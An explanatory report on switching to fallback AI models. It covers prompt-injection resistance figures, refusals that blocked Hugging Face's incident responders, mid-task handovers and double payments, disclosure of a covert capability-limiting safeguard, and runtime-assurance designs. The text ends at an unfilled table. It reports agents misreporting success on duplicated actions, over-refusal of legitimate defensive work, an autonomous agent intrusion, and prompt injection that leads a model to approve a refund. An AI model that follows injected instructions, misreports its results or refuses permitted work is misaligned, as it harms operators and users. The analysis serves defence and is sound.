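Attackers can put instructions in the emails, web pages or files that a model reads, which security researchers call *prompt injection*. For example, a letter to the pharmacy might contain a hidden instruction to approve a refund. A model with poor resistance may follow the instruction rather than treat it as part of the letter, as a more resistant model would.

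A substitute model can be much easier to attack than the main one. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and two government institutes, Anthropic reports that an attacker given 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5.5, 7.1% against the small model Haiku 5.5, and 83.2% against the earlier Haiku 4.5. When Claude went down on 3 September, Haiku was the only Anthropic model that still seemed to work, and Haiku 5.5 did not come out until October. A customer who fell back to Haiku that morning was therefore probably using Haiku 4.5.

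Haiku 5.5's overall figure is also an average that masks a weakness in computer use. Attackers succeeded in 0.2% of cases when the model was writing code, 4.0% when it was using other tools, and 24.4% when it was operating a computer through the screen. It could be a good substitute for a coding assistant but a poor one for an assistant that fills in web forms.

A weaker model is not always more vulnerable to prompt injection, and the ranking depends heavily on the test. In Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 versions (Sol, Terra and Luna), resisted best of the three. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own results, in which Sol came last. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition to attack many models, and *INFUSE*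 (2026) is a benchmark covering 19 models.

| Test | How it counted success | More capable model | Less capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, Claude | Within 15 attempts | Opus 5.5: 1.0% | Haiku 5.5: 7.1% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-5.6 | Within 15 attempts | Sol: 20.0% | Luna: 43.9% |
| Public competition | Per chat | Opus 4.5: 0.5% | Haiku 4.5: 1.3% |
| OpenAI's own tests | Per attempt | Sol: 3.77% | Luna: 2.94% |
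| Anthropic's browser test | Per attempt | Opus 5: 3.70% | Sonnet 5: 0.93% |
| Benchmark of 19 models | Per attack | GPT-5: 26.3% | GPT-5-Nano: 8.4% |

Haiku 4.5's measured resistance to attack depends heavily on the test method. Attackers beat it in 1.3% of chats in the competition, which counted every chat, including clumsy ones. They have an 83.2% chance on the Gray Swan benchmark, which allows 15 attempts and uses attacks chosen because they had already worked against several models. An operator who saw only the competition's figures might conclude that Haiku 4.5 was nearly as safe as Opus 4.5.

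A low attack success rate can also reflect incompetence, because a model has to understand a malicious instruction before it can carry it out. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested instructions hidden in web pages and found that they worked 4.2% of the time on small models and 1.2% on large ones. The rate for small models rose to 8.0% when they received the page as plain text. With raw page code, the models often failed before producing anything usable, so fewer attacks worked. Something similar may explain part of GPT-5-Nano's good result. If so, an operator who chose it as a substitute because it resists attacks would be choosing it partly for doing the work badly.

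*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* concludes that a model's family and training matter more to its resistance to prompt injection than its general capability does. This fits the mixed results in the table, and it means an operator cannot infer a substitute's resistance from its size or price.

Safeguards outside the model can make up for much of the difference. In Anthropic's browser test, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without such safeguards. Anthropic then added software that flags suspicious material before the model acts on it and blocks dangerous actions afterwards, and the rate fell to 0.08%. A fallback that keeps these protections loses much less security than one that bypasses them. Protections that belong to the main model's provider may not be available when the fallback model comes from another company.

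An attacker may also gain by forcing a service onto its weaker model. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), most attacks that worked on the strongest model also worked on the weaker ones, but many that worked on weaker models failed on the strongest. An operator should therefore judge a service's security by the least resistant model the service can switch to.

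### Refusals, and the Hugging Face breach

A fallback model may refuse different requests from the model it replaces. Anthropic gave its models 61 cyber-related requests that break its rules and 61 sensitive ones that it permits, and ran each request ten times. Haiku 4.5 refused 66.6% of the forbidden requests and helped with 88.7% of the permitted ones. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% and helped with 98.9%. An operator who fell back from Haiku 5.5 to Haiku 4.5 would get more harmful output and more refusals of legitimate work. The more capable Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of the forbidden requests, slightly fewer than Haiku 5.5.

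A substitute can also reduce one danger while increasing another. Anthropic found that Opus 5 scored slightly worse on some measures of good behaviour when its safety classifiers sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, which behaved less well. The company still judged the combination safer than Opus 5 alone because Opus 4.8 is less capable of doing serious damage.

In July 2026, refusals hindered people responding to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system broke in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several groups of machines over a weekend. The company did not then know whose agents they were. By 22 July, Willison was describing the incident as "OpenAI's accidental cyberattack".

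The responders wanted language models to help them read a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent it to leading commercial models over the internet. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. For this task, the effect was the same as if the models had been offline, and a different commercial model might well have refused too.

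The team switched to GLM 5.2, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. They ran it on their own machines, where no outside provider could block the requests. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. The switch also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

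Hugging Face's disclosure does not report how accurate GLM 5.2's analysis was, or describe any comparison with a human's or a second model's reading of the same events. A missed credential could have left the intruder with a way back in, which is more serious than the time responders would have lost on an invented event. Hugging Face partly guarded against this by starting to replace secrets beyond those it knew were affected.

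The model was also new, released by its Chinese maker, Z.ai, in mid-June, about a month before the attack (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). The disclosure does not mention any test of whether text in the log could mislead the model, even though an attacker had produced much of what it was reading and could have planted instructions there.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that commercial models are dangerous to rely on in such an emergency because they may refuse to examine malicious code or may flag the user's account. His company's business depends on open models, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the refusals did happen. The company was more moderate in its disclosure, where it said that the case is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models and that it is sharing its experience with the providers.

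Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model that they can run on their own machines, "vetted and ready before an incident". DeGrazia repeats this advice in *When Frontier Models Say No* and adds that a local model avoids providers' limits on how much investigators can send. She teaches a course on using local models for such investigations but does not recommend relying on them alone, because leading commercial models are usually better when they don't refuse the task.

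The advice is harder to follow for a company that does not already run AI models, because it would need suitable hardware and someone who knows how to use it. Preparation also includes testing the model once it is installed. The company could give it the log of an old intrusion that its investigators have fully analyzed, and count how many of the stolen credentials it misses.

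## What happens to a task already under way, and is the user told?

When a main system fails, some of its tasks are usually half done. Suppose the pharmacy uses a language-model *agent*, a model that can act through tools such as a payment system. A customer has asked it to refund one of her two orders, told it not to use her old card, and turned down a replacement. The agent has sent the refund request and is waiting for the payment system's reply when the model fails. The substitute receives only what the operator's software passes on in the *handover*. If something is missing, the substitute may issue the refund twice, send it to the old card, or order the replacement she declined.

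### What an agent carries in mid-task

The conversation is the easiest part to move, because the operator's software normally stores it and sends all of it with every request. The conversation includes the customer's messages, the agent's replies and the results of finished tool calls.

Private reasoning is harder to move. Many models write working notes before they answer, and these may be the only record of why the agent picked one order over the other. Anthropic returns the notes as encrypted blocks, which the customer's software sends back on the next turn. Claude Fable 5.1 can read notes from earlier Claude models, but those models cannot read its notes. If a conversation moves from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5, Anthropic removes the notes and Opus 5 has to plan the task again. Notes that the new model can read may still be of limited help, because a handover in mid-task usually passes on only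 partial reasoning. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) reports that one model's complete reasoning often helps another model reach the answer, while the effect of partial reasoning varies.

A *pending tool call* is a request to an outside program that has not yet returned a result. The agent's refund request in the example is one.

The *cached context* is text that the provider has processed and stored so that the model does not have to process the whole conversation again on each turn. Other models cannot use it. At Anthropic's prices, processing a 100,000-token conversation with Opus 5 costs about 5 cents with the cache and at least 50 cents without it. If thousands of conversations switch models at once, the substitute has to process all of them from the beginning at the time when it is busiest.

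Actions already taken outside the conversation remain in effect, regardless of what the software passes on. If the payment system has issued a refund, restoring an earlier copy of the conversation won't reverse it.

### Paying twice

When an agent sends a payment request and gets no reply, it can't tell whether the request failed to arrive, is still on its way, or went through but the reply was lost. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how nine models cope with this kind of uncertainty in 25,930 runs, using simulated services for payments, email, social media and similar work. The test software introduced faults and kept its own record of what each service had done.

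When an action succeeded but the reply was lost, six leading models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they almost always checked before trying again. Two weaker models repeated it in 18% of runs. Falling back to a weaker model during a network fault, when more replies are lost, may therefore lead to more double payments.

Checking doesn't help if the request is still on its way, because the agent finds no payment and sends another, and then both arrive. The leading models duplicated the action in 56% of these runs. Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this without a known limit on how late a request can arrive. An agent that always finishes the job must send the request again if the original was lost. But it can't tell a delayed request from a lost one until the delayed one arrives, so with a long enough delay it pays twice.

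Waiting works only when the delay is short and known. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, waiting two minutes raised the share of runs with the right result and no duplicates to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour raised it to only 84%.

The better remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that the agent attaches to a request so that the service carries out only one request with that label. When Li enabled keys on every service that needed them, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In 432 cases, agents repeated a delayed request with the original key, and none caused a duplicate. In two other cases, an agent made up a new key for the second attempt, and both produced a duplicate.

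Li did not change models during a task, but a handover makes that last mistake more likely. A substitute without access to the pending call also lacks its key, and will generate a new one. The operator's software can prevent this by building the key from the order, such as "refund for order 1234", so that any model working on that refund sends the same key. If the payment system doesn't accept keys, the operator should hold pending payments for a person to check. The operator can't rely on agents' own reports instead, because agents in Li's study reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

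### Changing models in mid-conversation

A model that takes over partway through a conversation may respond differently than if it had written the earlier replies itself, even when it can see the whole conversation. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of nine models. They had one model handle the early turns and another write the last reply, then compared that reply with the one the second model wrote when it handled the whole conversation.

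One of their tests adds requirements, such as a format or a compulsory word, at each of three turns, and counts a conversation as a success only if the last reply meets all of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded about 8 percentage points less often when it took over from GPT-5-nano than when it worked alone. GPT-5-nano succeeded 13 points more often when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5 than when it worked alone, probably because it copied the careful pattern of the earlier replies. This doesn't mean that the user did better than with Sonnet throughout.

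Of the 72 switches in this test, 18 had a statistically significant effect, compared with about four expected by chance. In the other test, which asks questions about a passage, the new model sometimes stayed consistent with an earlier wrong answer even though it could still read the passage. The models are now old and the researchers ran them with little reasoning, so the exact sizes of the effects matter less than the differences between pairs of models. Khraishi and colleagues advise operators to replay past conversations through a proposed substitute, record which model wrote each turn, and monitor the first reply after a switch.

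Models also lose track of decisions when there is no switch to another model. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models and found that accuracy fell by 5.55 points when the user proposed a change and accepted it, and by 8.06 points when the user rejected it. The pharmacy's customer turned down a replacement, which is the harder case. If the handover summary mentions the replacement but leaves out her refusal, the substitute model has no way to know she refused it.

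In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) gave the new model either the full history, a summary by the outgoing model, or no history. The first model's file edits always stayed in place. The study used 500 real software-repair tasks and seven switch points, the latest at the median length of the first model's own runs on tasks of similar difficulty. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over the tasks that lasted long enough for a switch.

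| What the new model received | Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 65.6 | 81.0 | 69.2 | 67.5 |
| Summary | 66.8 | 79.8 | 71.8 | 68.8 |
| Edited files only | 60.9 | 75.4 | 72.4 | 79.7 |
| *Weaker model alone* | 54.6 | 63.6 | 60.7 | 58.7 |
| *Stronger model alone* | 75.8 | 85.8 | 79.2 | 83.7 |

The first two columns resemble a fallback, with a weaker model taking over. The weaker model did better with the stronger model's history or a summary than with the files alone, so an operator should pass on as much context as it safely can. The last two columns resemble a return to the main system, where the stronger model did best without the weaker model's history. Ganz and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, so differences of a point or two mean little.

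### Anthropic's fallback, step by step

Anthropic has published a detailed description of a working handover between models. The handover is used for routine rerouting, when a safety classifier flags a request and both models are running normally. Operators planning for incidents can still learn from its rules and from the cases those rules don't cover.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a declined request comes back as a successful response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping, so monitoring that counts errors will miss it. Anthropic's own apps switch to another model automatically unless the user turns this off. Companies that build on the API, the interface for other software, have to request the switch. They can accept Anthropic's choice of substitute or name up to three models from a permitted list. Some refusals have no recommended substitute, and those requests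 remain declined.

If the classifier acts before the model has written anything, the substitute model receives the same request and answers it. The response names the model that answered and marks where the handover happened.

If the first model declines halfway through an answer that the user is watching appear, the substitute continues from the text already on the screen, so one answer may come from two models. Only the text of the partial answer carries over. On later turns, the customer's software must leave out the first model's reasoning from before the switch and any unfinished calls to the customer's own tools. If the software delivers answers only once they are complete, the substitute starts again without the partial text.

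Leaving an unfinished tool call out of the conversation is safe if nothing has acted on it. But software that starts each call as soon as it appears may already have sent a refund, for example, and the later conversation would not show it. The operator needs a separate record of actions that the substitute system or a person can check.

Continuing from partial text can introduce errors. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (Yu, 2026) describes a translation service that tried to save every complete sentence when a model stopped partway. It sometimes matched a saved sentence to the wrong place in the source. The next model then skipped a sentence, but the translation still read smoothly. The service now saves sentences only when it can match the paragraphs before them to the source. Yu tested these rules on prepared cases and did not measure the quality of the resumed translations.

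After a switch, follow-up requests in the same conversation go straight to the substitute for about an hour. This avoids paying for another refusal on every turn, since the flagged material is still in the conversation. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the hour and warns that the original model may get a request at any time. The fallback setting doesn't apply to requests that an agent's tools make to other models, so customers have to set up any fallback there separately.

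Overloads and server errors do not trigger the fallback, so a customer who had set it up would still have received errors on 3 September. If the substitute is overloaded, the customer gets the original refusal and the name of a model to try directly. Anthropic therefore tells customers to arrange enough capacity on the substitute to handle the refusals they expect. A customer with enough capacity for 5% of its requests would need twenty times as much to move all of them to the substitute in an outage.

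### How often it happens

At Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, based on its own early data across all kinds of use. Outside testers asked harder, more scientific questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index and refusals on about 35% of those in Agents' Last Exam, some of them mid-task. These rates count tasks rather than sessions, so they do not contradict Anthropic's figure, but a laboratory that relied on that figure would have been badly unprepared for interruptions to this kind of work.

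*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The figure is Anthropic's own measurement and covers only biology. Anthropic had made the original classifier broad because it preferred many false alarms to delaying the model by weeks or months. Everyday health questions benefit most from the change, while requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

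### Should the user know?

Fable 5 originally had one hidden safeguard. When it detected requests related to building advanced AI models, it weakened the answer without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Researchers found the passage within hours of the launch on 9 June. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the safeguard "could silently damage all sorts of work", in a post that WinBuzzer quotes.

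Anthropic apologised the next day and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and Fortune (2026) reports that API customers would receive a reason. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusal altogether.

Not telling users about a safeguard can make it harder to evade. Users who see a notice can reword a request until the notice disappears, but without one they may not realise that a safeguard caused a poor answer. According to WinBuzzer, Anthropic has warned that visible safeguards may be easier to get around and may produce more false alarms. During an incident, attackers could also learn from a notice that a less guarded model is in service.

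The case for telling users is stronger. A user who knows that a weaker model answered can check the answer, wait, or ask elsewhere. Secrecy also harms people whose requests the safeguard never touched, because every AI researcher who got a poor answer from Fable 5 had reason to suspect the safeguard. Anthropic already told users when it rerouted requests about cyberattacks and biology, where evading a safeguard could do far more damage, so it is hard to see why AI research needed more secrecy.

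The worry about attackers is mostly a reason to limit how much detail the notice includes. The pharmacy could write, "We are running a simpler service today. For questions about medicines, please telephone." This gives customers the information they need without naming the model or the fault.

Some users will want to decide for themselves whether to continue with a substitute model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes a notice and a label on each answer from the substitute, and a setting that pauses the conversation instead of switching. A pause suits a scientist comparing results better than a customer who is reporting an overdose and needs help immediately.

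The operator needs a fuller record than the user. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mid-task model switches appeared only in a separate log, so testers had to search it to find out which model had done the work. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute that records both the requested model and the one that responded, counts the switches in each test, and lets testers find the affected tests afterwards. Testers can also set the software to stop a test when a model refuses, since a refusal normally scores zero, the same as a wrong answer.

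### Going back to the main system

The main system may start responding again before it is fit to use. The operator should know what failed, confirm that the repair is in place, and test the system on requests from the incident, including the ones that failed. The operator can then send a small share of new tasks to the main system and increase that share while results stay good.

Once a conversation has moved to a fallback model, Anthropic generally advises customers to keep it there. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the fallback model until the user switches back. Switching back can trigger the same classifier again because the flagged request is still in the history.

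Results from Ganz and colleagues suggest that long tasks often shouldn't return with their full history either. When Opus 4.7 took over Haiku 4.5's work with the full history, it solved 69.2% of tasks at an average of $1.61. Discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus would have solved 79.2% for $0.90, including the cost of the discarded work. With the GPT models, starting again cost more than continuing, $0.51 against $0.36, but solved 83.7% instead of 67.5%.

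Restarting a task only makes sense if the substitute has done nothing outside the conversation. A software repair can be restarted because the old files are still there, but restarting a refund could issue a second one. Switching back partway through may also do less harm in customer conversations. When Ganz and colleagues used tasks whose requirements arrived gradually, switching to the stronger Claude model recovered 86% of its advantage over the weaker one, because the stronger model received the last requirements. None of these experiments went from a strong model to a weak one and back, as an incident would, so an operator should test that sequence on its own tasks.

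Switching back and forth between models can do more harm than staying on either one. Suppose the main model works for four minutes, fails for one, and repeats this for an hour. Software that responds to every change will switch 24 times, and each switch may lose a constraint or repeat an action. If the software returns to the main model only after 15 minutes without a failure, it will switch once. The substitute will then also run during 44 minutes when the main model was working, which is acceptable if the substitute is adequate for an hour. For this reason, engineers usually make the software slower to return to the main model than to leave it.

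The operator then has to decide which of the substitute's outputs to recheck. Yu's translation service marks text from its emergency translator, so a reader can ask for a better version later. Most services can't redo everything, so they should start with outputs that still affect somebody, such as a dose a patient is taking or a message the substitute marked as not urgent. If the incident was misbehaviour by the main system, the operator has to start with what that system produced before anyone noticed.

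At the hospital whose small model leaves two urgent messages a day unflagged, the restored main model could reread the roughly 904 messages left unflagged after a day on the small model. At its usual error rates, it would find nearly two of the missed urgent messages on average and send the nurses about 47 messages to read, within the 54 or so they could still read. It would probably do somewhat worse, because messages that one model misses tend to be hard for another too.

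For payments, the operator should instead compare the payment system's records with the orders to find refunds that went through twice or not at all. The comparison should include refunds that were pending when the main system failed.

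## When can fixed rules or a simple controller safely take over?

Fixed rules and simple controllers are easier to predict than a second language model, which can surprise its operator in much the same ways as the first. For some machines, an engineer can prove that a simple controller will prevent a particular harm, whatever the main system did before the switch. The proof requires conditions that hold for braking a car but not for managing a pharmacy's inbox.

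### Two controllers and a monitor

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a design called the *Simplex architecture*. A high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system in normal operation. A monitor watches the system and, if it approaches an unsafe state, hands control to a simple controller that engineers have verified. Crenshaw (2008) describes the design as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers and install updates on safety-critical systems.

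Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the idea with a program that sorts a list. The program has a slow sorting method that is proven correct and a fast one that is unverified, and it runs the fast one first. Protective software lets the fast method rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and a quick pass through the result checks whether they are in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow method sorts the list, so the final answer is always right, however bad the fast method is.

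Software can rarely check a controller's commands this way, so Sha's monitor checks what state a command would lead to. It allows a command, even if nobody can judge whether it is correct, as long as the simple controller could still recover afterwards. His real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is elaborate, while its secondary controller uses control laws that had been in service on the Boeing 747 for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the older laws can keep it stable.

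*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides based on Sha's, gives a reason to prefer one simple backup to several complex ones. The slides model the probability that software works for a time *t* as e^(−*kCt*/*E*), where *C* is its complexity, *E* is the effort spent developing it, and *k* is a constant. Suppose a single version built with all the available effort has a 90.5% chance of working. If that effort were split equally among three versions, each would have a 74.1% chance of working, and at least two of the three would work 83.3% of the time. If a tenth of the effort instead went into a backup that is a tenth as complex, the main version or the backup would work 99.0% of the time.

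The formula is assumed, not measured, and the last figure also assumes that the two fail independently and that the switch always works correctly. Copies of a learned component would do worse because they are vulnerable to the same design faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes. The simple backup also covers only the part of the job that safety requires. For example, when power steering fails, the driver can still steer but has to use more force.

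*Runtime assurance* is the general name for designs in which a monitor overrides a complex controller before the system becomes unsafe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller. This would suit operators of AI systems, whose suppliers replace models every few months. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller only has to keep the system safe and doesn't need to offer the same functions as the main one.

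### When a car has to brake

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state in which the harm has not happened. For a car driving towards a wall, this means every state in which it hasn't hit the wall. The smaller *safe set* contains only the states from which the controller can keep the car from ever hitting the wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour is still in the constraint set, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes could stop it in time.

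Suppose the car travels at speed *v* and the simple controller only brakes, slowing the car at rate *b*. The car needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop, so it is in the safe set if the wall is at least that far away. At 10 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², that distance is 10 metres.

A monitor that waited until the wall was exactly 10 metres away would often switch too late, because it checks the distance only at intervals. Between two checks, the complex controller might do the worst thing possible and accelerate. If it accelerates at a rate *a* for an interval *t*, the car covers *vt* + *at*²/2 and reaches a speed of *v* + *at*. It then needs (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to braking at once if the wall is nearer than

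*vt* + *at*²/2 + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*)

With a possible acceleration of 2 m/s² and a check every 0.1 seconds, the three terms are 1, 0.01 and 10.4 metres, a total of about 11.4 metres. With one check a second, they are 10, 1 and 14.4 metres, a total of 25.4 metres. The slower monitor is just as safe, but it takes control from the complex controller far more often. In a car park, where there is usually something within 25 metres, the complex controller would hardly ever drive at this speed.

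The guarantee holds only if the numbers in the formula are accurate. Suppose the distance sensor reads 11.5 metres when the wall is 10.5 metres away, so the monitor lets the car continue. If the car accelerates until the next check, it will hit the wall at about 3 metres per second despite full braking. A reading that arrives 0.1 seconds late has nearly the same effect, because the car has moved a metre in the meantime. A wet road can cause a faster collision. If the brakes achieve only half the expected 5 m/s², a car that the monitor let through at just over 11.4 metres can hit the wall at about 7 metres per second.

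Engineers can allow for sensor errors and wet roads, but every allowance makes the monitor interrupt earlier. They may also be unable to write a formula for the safe set of a more complicated machine. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the monitor repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre from the machine's current state and switches to the backup while the simulation still ends safely. Simulation errors matter more the further ahead the monitor has to simulate. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) similarly concludes that safe switching depends on how well engineers can describe the region from which the backup can recover.

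The braking proof also covers only one harm, hitting the wall. It assumes that a stationary car is safe, which may be false in traffic. An aeroplane can't stop in flight, so engineers may instead choose a circle that it can fly safely, and for a spacecraft they may choose a safe orbit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work on runtime filters for vehicles mostly checks for collisions, road boundaries and the feasibility of the next manoeuvre, rather than whether the vehicle can still complete its mission.

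### A rescue, and the price of a false alarm

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The main controller here was a person, and the monitor could trigger the recovery without identifying why he had stopped flying.

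Hobbs and colleagues report that the system's designers ranked their requirements in an unexpected order: first do no harm, then do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. This order proved critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. To find the right moment to act, researchers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers counted a recovery as nuisance-free if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

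The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm an interruption does. Designers can make a lift door very sensitive because an unnecessary reopening does little harm. Passengers can wait or take the stairs. But at the hospital, every false alarm from the keyword rules took up some of the nurses' reading time.

### Insulin pumps that lose their sensor

Some simple substitutes have to keep working because stopping is dangerous. An automated insulin pump takes readings from a glucose sensor under the skin, usually every five minutes, and adjusts the dose. Too much insulin can make the wearer unconscious. Without any, a person with type 1 diabetes can develop a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood within hours. The pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered, so a wearer's glucose can be normal even when the pump can no longer prevent a dangerous fall.

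When Medtronic's MiniMed 780G loses its sensor readings, it delivers insulin for up to four hours at a fixed rate based on the wearer's recent doses, then switches to a preprogrammed rate. Insulet's Omnipod 5 waits for 20 minutes without readings, then uses the lower of its programmed and learned rates. The lower rate is usually more cautious because too little insulin tends to do harm more slowly than too much, which gives the wearer time to test their blood and correct the dose.

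A US device rule, 21 CFR 880.5730, requires makers of pumps that take commands from a separate controller to keep treatment safe when the pump loses contact with the controller, for example by returning to a pre-programmed, safe rate. They must also test how the pump handles commands and faults that arise during the interruption. The rule addresses the link to the controller, but a controller without a sensor is in a similar position because it has nothing to base a dose on.

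A fixed rate doesn't help if the pump has no power. In 2024, a fault in Tandem's iPhone app made it crash and restart repeatedly, which drained the batteries of connected pumps until some shut down. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a recall and reported 224 injuries and no deaths. The failure of an accessory app could therefore stop both automatic dosing and the fixed rate that should have replaced it.

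A wrong reading can also be harder to handle than a missing one, because it doesn't trigger the switch. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors were giving falsely low readings, and reported 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths possibly linked to them. Many of those affected may not have used an automated pump. But a pump that received such readings would have cut the dose, and would not have reverted to the fixed rate unless it could detect the error.

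### Old rules behind a new system

*JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps fixed rules in reserve. A remote language model plans observations for a solar telescope in China, using reports on clouds, solar flares and image quality. If the model fails to answer three times in a row, with a limit of five seconds each time, the software switches to a reduced mode within a minute. The reports then become plain summaries of data, and the design calls for a model on a local machine to make the decisions. If that model fails too, the telescope's older rule-based system takes over, and after that people do.

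The older system is a reasonable substitute because it had already run for two and a half years. Separate software also checks every command against the telescope's physical limits, whichever system issued it, and electrical and mechanical safeguards back up that software. However, a single successful call to the remote model ends the reduced mode, so an unreliable connection could make the system switch back and forth.

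On archived images from ten dates, the new system detected every case of cloud with no false alarms. On ten dates it also counted 102 active regions on the Sun, compared with 100 in the official reports. These results measure how well the system reads images and are little evidence of how well its fallback works. The local model still needs suitable hardware. Tong and colleagues' checks support the claim that a mistaken command is unlikely to damage the telescope. They don't support the broader claim that the telescope can never become less capable than it was under the old rules, because a command can be within every limit and still point the instrument at the wrong thing during a flare.

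The old rules also have gaps, which is the reason for adding a language model. They recognise only clear and cloudy skies, while the site often has broken cloud. If a flare begins under broken cloud in a moderate wind, someone has to weigh the value of the observation against the chance of spoiling it, and the rules don't cover that combination. Engineers could add a rule for it, but they would have to change code they had already validated.

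Thresholds can also be wrong from the start or go out of date. Clouds leave stripes in some of the telescope's images, and the software gives each image a score that falls when stripes appear. On one day's data, clear images scored about 0.116 and cloudy ones about 0.063, so a threshold of 0.09 would have seemed sensible. But clear images in a wider set averaged only 0.075, so that threshold would have labelled a typical clear image as cloudy. Tong and colleagues settled on 0.07. Engineers may not notice such an error in a fallback that runs twice a year, particularly if they keep adjusting only the main system.

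### Card payments while the bank is offline

When a customer pays by card, the card network normally asks the customer's bank to approve the payment. The bank checks the balance and looks for signs of fraud, often with a learned model. If the bank doesn't answer, the network can decide on its behalf using *stand-in* rules the bank agreed to beforehand, such as limits on the amount of each purchase and the number of purchases per day. Shops can keep selling, but the network doesn't have the bank's current information about the account.

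Suppose a bank allows up to five stand-in purchases a day of no more than €100 each. An honest customer with €2,000 in her account can't buy a €140 train ticket, but a thief with a stolen card can spend €99 five times. A gang with 2,000 stolen cards can take €990,000 in a day. Thieves can find the limit by trying different amounts. Because it stays the same for every card, it is easier to find than any blind spots in the bank's usual model.

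The bank can vary the limit between cards or lower it as the outage continues. Either change makes the rules harder to exploit but leads to more refusals that staff can't explain to an honest customer. If inflation has doubled prices since the bank chose the limit, the rules will also block ordinary purchases that they were meant to allow.

News that a fallback is weak can spread quickly. On 12 October 2013, a failed test of backup power at Xerox disrupted the cards that low-income families in 17 US states used to buy food. Louisiana's emergency procedure limited purchases to $50, but Walmart shops in Springhill and Mansfield accepted the cards with no limit, and customers emptied the shelves within hours. The crude $50 limit would have restricted losses while still letting families buy food, but it depended on shops applying it.

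### An ambulance treated like any other car

A fallback can improve the average result while failing the people who need the service most. Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, tested an experimental traffic-signal controller. When a dispatcher writes that an ambulance is coming, a language model lists the 16 possible movements through the junction and marks those that need priority. A second learned controller uses this list, queue lengths and waiting times to choose the signals every 30 seconds. If the language model fails, the software fills the list with zeros and the second controller keeps running.

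The researchers simulated a four-way junction and made the language model fail at random in a chosen share of the runs.

| Runs in which the language model failed | Average wait for emergency vehicles | Average wait for all vehicles | Vehicles through the junction per interval |
|---|---|---|---|
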